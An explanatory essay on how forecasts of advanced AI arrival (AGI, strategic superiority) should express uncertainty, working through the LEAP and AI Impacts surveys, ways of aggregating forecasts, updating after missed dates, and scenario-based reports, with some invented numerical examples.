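Forecasters have no trend in strategic skill to extrapolate, so any date they give for machines surpassing human strategists is very uncertain. AI forecasters have stated their uncertainty in very different ways, and some leave out so much that two readers could read the same sentence and plan for different decades.

### From a bare date to a distribution

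| Form | Example | What a reader can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare date | The *State of AI Report*: "AGI 2027" | What would count as AGI, and how likely it is |
| Words | The White House in 2016: "very unlikely" within 20 years | Whether this means 2% or 20% |
| One probability by one date | Carlsmith: 65% by 2070 | How the 65% is spread over the 49 years |
| Median | AI Impacts' 2023 survey: HLMI by 2047 | How much earlier or later it could come |
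| Probability, then dates if it happens | LEAP: 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if so | The overall chance by a given year, without a calculation |
| Range of model runs | AI Futures Project: a date from each run | How likely the model is to be wrong |

A median alone can mislead because it doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Two forecasters might both give a median of 2035, but one puts 80% of the probability between 2033 and 2037 and the other puts 80% between 2027 and 2090. Only the second forecast gives much reason to prepare for 2028.

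A range of model runs comes closest to a full distribution, but each run changes only the inputs and keeps the same equations. In the AI Futures Project's model, the acceleration that METR's assessment implied in November had less than a 4% chance of happening. Changing one parameter in that model could move the forecast date from 2028 to 2049. A forecaster who distrusts a model should therefore widen its range as well as move its median.

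### What a usable forecast states

Somebody has to judge whether a forecast event has happened, and the chance that they will judge wrongly can change the forecast. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal imagines a panellist who gives rapid AI progress a 23% chance. The panellist expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time if it happens, and to announce it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel will announce rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. Reporting 36% as the panellist's estimate of the chance of rapid progress would overstate that estimate by more than half.

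LEAP's AGI question asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. If the panel is slow to agree, that date will be later than the arrival of AGI. titotal suggests asking people both what they think will happen and what they think the panel will say. Readers mostly want to know what people think will happen, but only the forecasts of what the panel will say can be scored.

A forecast's probability also depends on the conditions it assumes. The AI Futures Project bases its recent dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance by 2030 on that assumption, a 20% chance if governments intervene to slow AI down, and a one in four chance that they will intervene. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, which a reader given only the 60% figure couldn't calculate.

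A forecast should give several points on the distribution, and the chance that the event never happens or comes after the last date considered. It should also state its basis, so that readers can tell whether two forecasts are independent. For example, two forecasts that both extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

Here is how a forecast of strategic superiority might look. All the details and numbers are invented.

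| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI wins at least 60 of 100 month-long negotiations against professional negotiators who have AI advisers |
| Judge | Three retired labour arbitrators, who don't know which side was the machine |
| Conditions | No war or government ban that stops AI development for more than a year |
| Dates | 10% by 2028, 25% by 2030, 50% by 2036, 75% by 2060 |
| Not by 2100 | 15% |
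| Basis | The trend in software, moved later by judgement because nobody has measured a trend in negotiation |

Sixty wins is two standard errors above an even score, so luck would rarely produce it. The event still leaves out much of the dock strike, including the four years it takes to find out whether a settlement was any good, but people could agree on whether the event had happened.

### What LEAP's 2050 amounts to

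The 2050 date that the Forecasting Research Institute reported applies only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. To get the overall chance by each year, multiply that 80% by the chance given for the year:

| Year | Chance by then, if most panellists agree before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
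| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers therefore imply a 40% chance by 2050. If the overall chance rises in a straight line from there to 60% in 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2058, eight years later than the date in the institute's headline finding. The remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI arrives after 2100, that it never arrives, and that it arrives but most panellists refuse to recognise it.

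The calculation is only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 50%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving this century. If it does, they think the chance that it arrives by 2050 is 50%, 20% and 90% respectively. Their overall chances for 2050 are then 25%, 16% and 90%, with a median of 25%, but multiplying the two medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panellist's own answers before taking the median.

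### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts has a harder job because it must fit a curve to each respondent's three answers before averaging the curves. Adamczewski repeated both steps on the 2023 answers with several methods to see how much the choice of method mattered.

AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, so a curve can pass through two points exactly but usually not through three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cuts the chance of it taking longer from 10% to 0.02%. The fitting method allowed this because it treated the gap between 90% and 99.98% as no worse than one between 50% and 60%. A gamma curve also eventually climbs to 100%, so it can't represent the view that machines may never reach that level.

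Adamczewski replaced these with curves that pass through all three points. The combined result hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

How the curves are combined matters much more. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. If five researchers give an event chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%, the mean is 32% and the median is 5%. The actual answers about full automation of labour (FAOL) were similarly lopsided for 2040 and 2060, when most respondents gave it a very low chance and a few gave it a high one. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of answers was near 0% and another was near 100%, so no average describes them well.

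Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work. When respondents estimated how many years it would take for FAOL to reach a 50% chance, a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. It combines 1% and 10% into 3.2%, where an ordinary mean gives 5.5%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the geometric method gives 1.0% and the ordinary mean still gives about 5%. The extra influence makes sense if the person who said 0.1% has good grounds for it, but many such answers may just be overconfident. Adamczewski couldn't use the method on the survey because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer overrides everyone else's.

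| Questions and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | About 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 reflects a sizeable minority who doubted that full automation would be certain even centuries from now. Their answers affect a mean much more than a median. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it only because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. So 2047 and 2073 are both defensible summaries, and the second doesn't correct the first, though 2073 also draws on the answers about occupations, which gave much later dates.

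Adamczewski advises giving two points on the curve and the range of opinion around them. The combined chance for 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents put it below 1% and another quarter above 60%. Few readers see these details. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

The band that AI Impacts drew around its curve shows how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers. The band is narrow because thousands of researchers responded. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

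### Doubt within one person and disagreement between people

Two panels can produce the same spread of dates for different reasons. Suppose both members of one panel think AGI is equally likely to come in 2035 or 2055, while on another panel one member is certain of 2035 and the other is certain of 2055. Pooling the forecasts gives each year a 50% chance in both cases. The spread comes from uncertainty that both members share on the first panel, and from disagreement on the second, where at least one member must be wrong.

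Murphy and colleagues separated the two kinds of variation in LEAP's first three waves. If forecaster *i*'s distribution has mean *μᵢ* and variance *σᵢ²*, the variance of the pooled distribution is

total variance = average of the *σᵢ²* + variance of the *μᵢ*.

The first term is doubt within individuals and the second is disagreement between them. Across the questions that let experts give a range, doubt made up 49% of the total and disagreement 51%. Among members of the public, doubt made up only 37%. These questions were about things such as test scores and AI use at work, so the split could be different for AGI.

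A typical expert's forecast understates the uncertainty. For the share of American working hours that AI will assist in 2030, the typical expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, while those of the experts' pooled distribution were 7.3% and 34.6%.

The two kinds of variation also call for different remedies: only new evidence will help when everyone is unsure, but when people disagree, it may help to find out what divides them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress. A better forecast of when such AI will arrive would therefore settle little of this disagreement.

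Murphy and colleagues mention in a footnote that pooling well-calibrated forecasts this way can produce a badly calibrated one. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%. The problem is smaller when forecasters rely on the same evidence, as many AI forecasters do with METR's charts.

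### Averaging two views that hardly overlap

Averaging causes more trouble when forecasters disagree about how AI develops. In an invented example, one forecast of when a milestone will arrive extends recent trends, and the other resembles a cautious panel's.

| View | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2039 | Chance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Panel | 5% | 20% | 15% |
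| Average of the two | 42.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

The average, which statisticians call a mixture, passes 50% at 2030 + 9 × (50 − 42.5)/12.5, or in about 2035. Someone who prepared for 2035 would be planning for a period when the milestone is unlikely to arrive on either view, because it has probably arrived by 2030 on the trend view and probably hasn't arrived by 2039 on the panel view.

The median also depends heavily on how much weight someone gives each view. With 60% on the trend view, the mixture reaches 50% in 2030. With 40%, it has reached only 48% by 2039, so a modest change in weight moves the median by about a decade.

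The mixture is still useful to someone who has to act before 2030 and needs one probability, because 42.5% reflects equal trust in the two views. But the forecaster should also show each view separately, and the weights. Forecasters who mix models, such as Kwa's and the AI Futures Project's, should do the same if the models give very different dates.

### Long tails and missed dates

Most careful forecasts of AI stretch much further on the late side than on the early side. This is partly because an event can't arrive before today but can be any number of years away, and partly because forecasters tend to be unsure by a multiple rather than a fixed number of years. Someone who expects a ten-year wait, but thinks it could be half or twice as long, allows for the event coming five years early or ten years late. The AI Futures Project adds that it expects growth in computing power and staff to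 slow over time, so progress is slower in its model's later scenarios.

When a date passes without the event, the forecaster has to remove the probability before that date and scale up the rest. If *F*(*t*) is the original chance of the event by year *t*, then once year *s* has passed without it, the new chance is

(*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)) / (1 − *F*(*s*)).

If most LEAP panellists still don't think AGI exists in 2050, the original forecast won't have failed, because it gave that outcome a 60% chance. The chance of a majority agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists would then drop from 80% to (80 − 40)/60, or 67%, and the median date would move from about 2058 to about 2082. The median wait would still be about 32 years, as it was in 2026.

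More information can leave a forecaster less certain. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its range of dates for the automated coder, the project replied that it should on average. But it added that if the dates seemed to be moving later, the forecasters might become less confident, because their doubt would be spread over more years.

When a forecast date passes without the milestone, readers should also put less trust in the view that produced the date. In the invented example, the chance of reaching the end of 2030 without the milestone was 20% under the trend view and 95% under the panel view. A reader who began by trusting them equally should now give the trend view a weight of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95), or 17%. The chance that the milestone arrives by 2039 is then about 22%. If the milestone had arrived by the end of 2030, the trend view's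 weight would have risen to 94%. A forecaster who postpones the trend's date by three years but trusts the trend as much as before has failed to adjust these weights.

Why a forecast missed its date also matters. If AI can do month-long tasks on schedule but companies still need their human researchers, the trend was right and the threshold was wrong. If the time horizon has stopped growing, there is much less reason to expect the milestone soon.

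### Whether to give numbers at all

A forecaster might give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a 30% chance that machines will achieve strategic superiority by 2035. The rain forecast is based on thousands of similar days, but the forecast for 2035 has no comparable basis, and one surprising report could double it. Critics of precise probabilities object that a single number hides this difference. Some would give a range, such as 10% to 60%, or list the probability from each reasonable model without averaging them. Others prefer to describe scenarios without numbers.

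Several official reports in 2026 described possible futures without assigning probabilities to them. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the first, AI stays roughly where it was in 2025, and in the last, it matches or surpasses people at most mental work. They write that "probabilities are not assigned" because the future is so uncertain. The nine experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions, and Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four futures.

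In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the same four scenarios and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five "plausible and stretching" scenarios to help policymakers test their assumptions.

Scenarios work well for that purpose. A ministry can ask what it would do in each one, and officials who disagree about the odds may still find measures that help in all of them. Scenarios are harder to use when preparing for one takes money needed for another. Suppose the port operator in the dock strike could spend $1 million on training that would save it $10 million if the union had a superhuman strategist by 2030. The training is worth buying, on average, if the chance is above 10%. "Plausible" could mean 3% or 50%, so it doesn't help the operator decide. A range of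 5% to 40% doesn't settle the matter either, but it shows that the decision depends on evidence the operator lacks or on how much risk it will accept. A single estimate of 15% would favor buying the training, but it might express more confidence than anyone should have.

The main reply to the critics is that nobody can score a forecast without numbers. For example, whatever AI is like in 2030, it will probably resemble one of the four scenarios that the OECD paper called plausible. Ranges have a milder form of the problem, since someone who always answers "0% to 100%" is never wrong. titotal reports that the Forecasting Research Institute defends its awkward questions about what panellists will say by arguing that it needs answers it can score, to learn over time which groups forecast well.

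An annex to the OECD paper shows what numbers add. For each scenario, Hobbs and colleagues extended METR's time horizon for 80% success, starting from GPT-5's 26 minutes and a doubling time of seven months:

| Scenario | Rule for the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice its current length |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last |
| Progress continues | Each doubling takes seven months |
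| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Nine months later, the horizon is at most 52 minutes in the stalling scenario and little more than an hour even in the accelerating one. In May 2026 METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, and Hobbs and colleagues call their projections illustrative. But within three months of the scenarios' publication, AI had gone well past the ceiling in one of them and was ahead of the pace in the other three. A set of scenarios, like a probability distribution, can be too narrow, and readers couldn't have seen that here from the verbal descriptions alone.

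Forecasters can answer much of the critics' objection by giving a number and saying what would change it. Bengio and colleagues cite a small study that did this. It asked for the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects. If AI later does that, readers will know how much the superforecasters thought it should raise the estimate.
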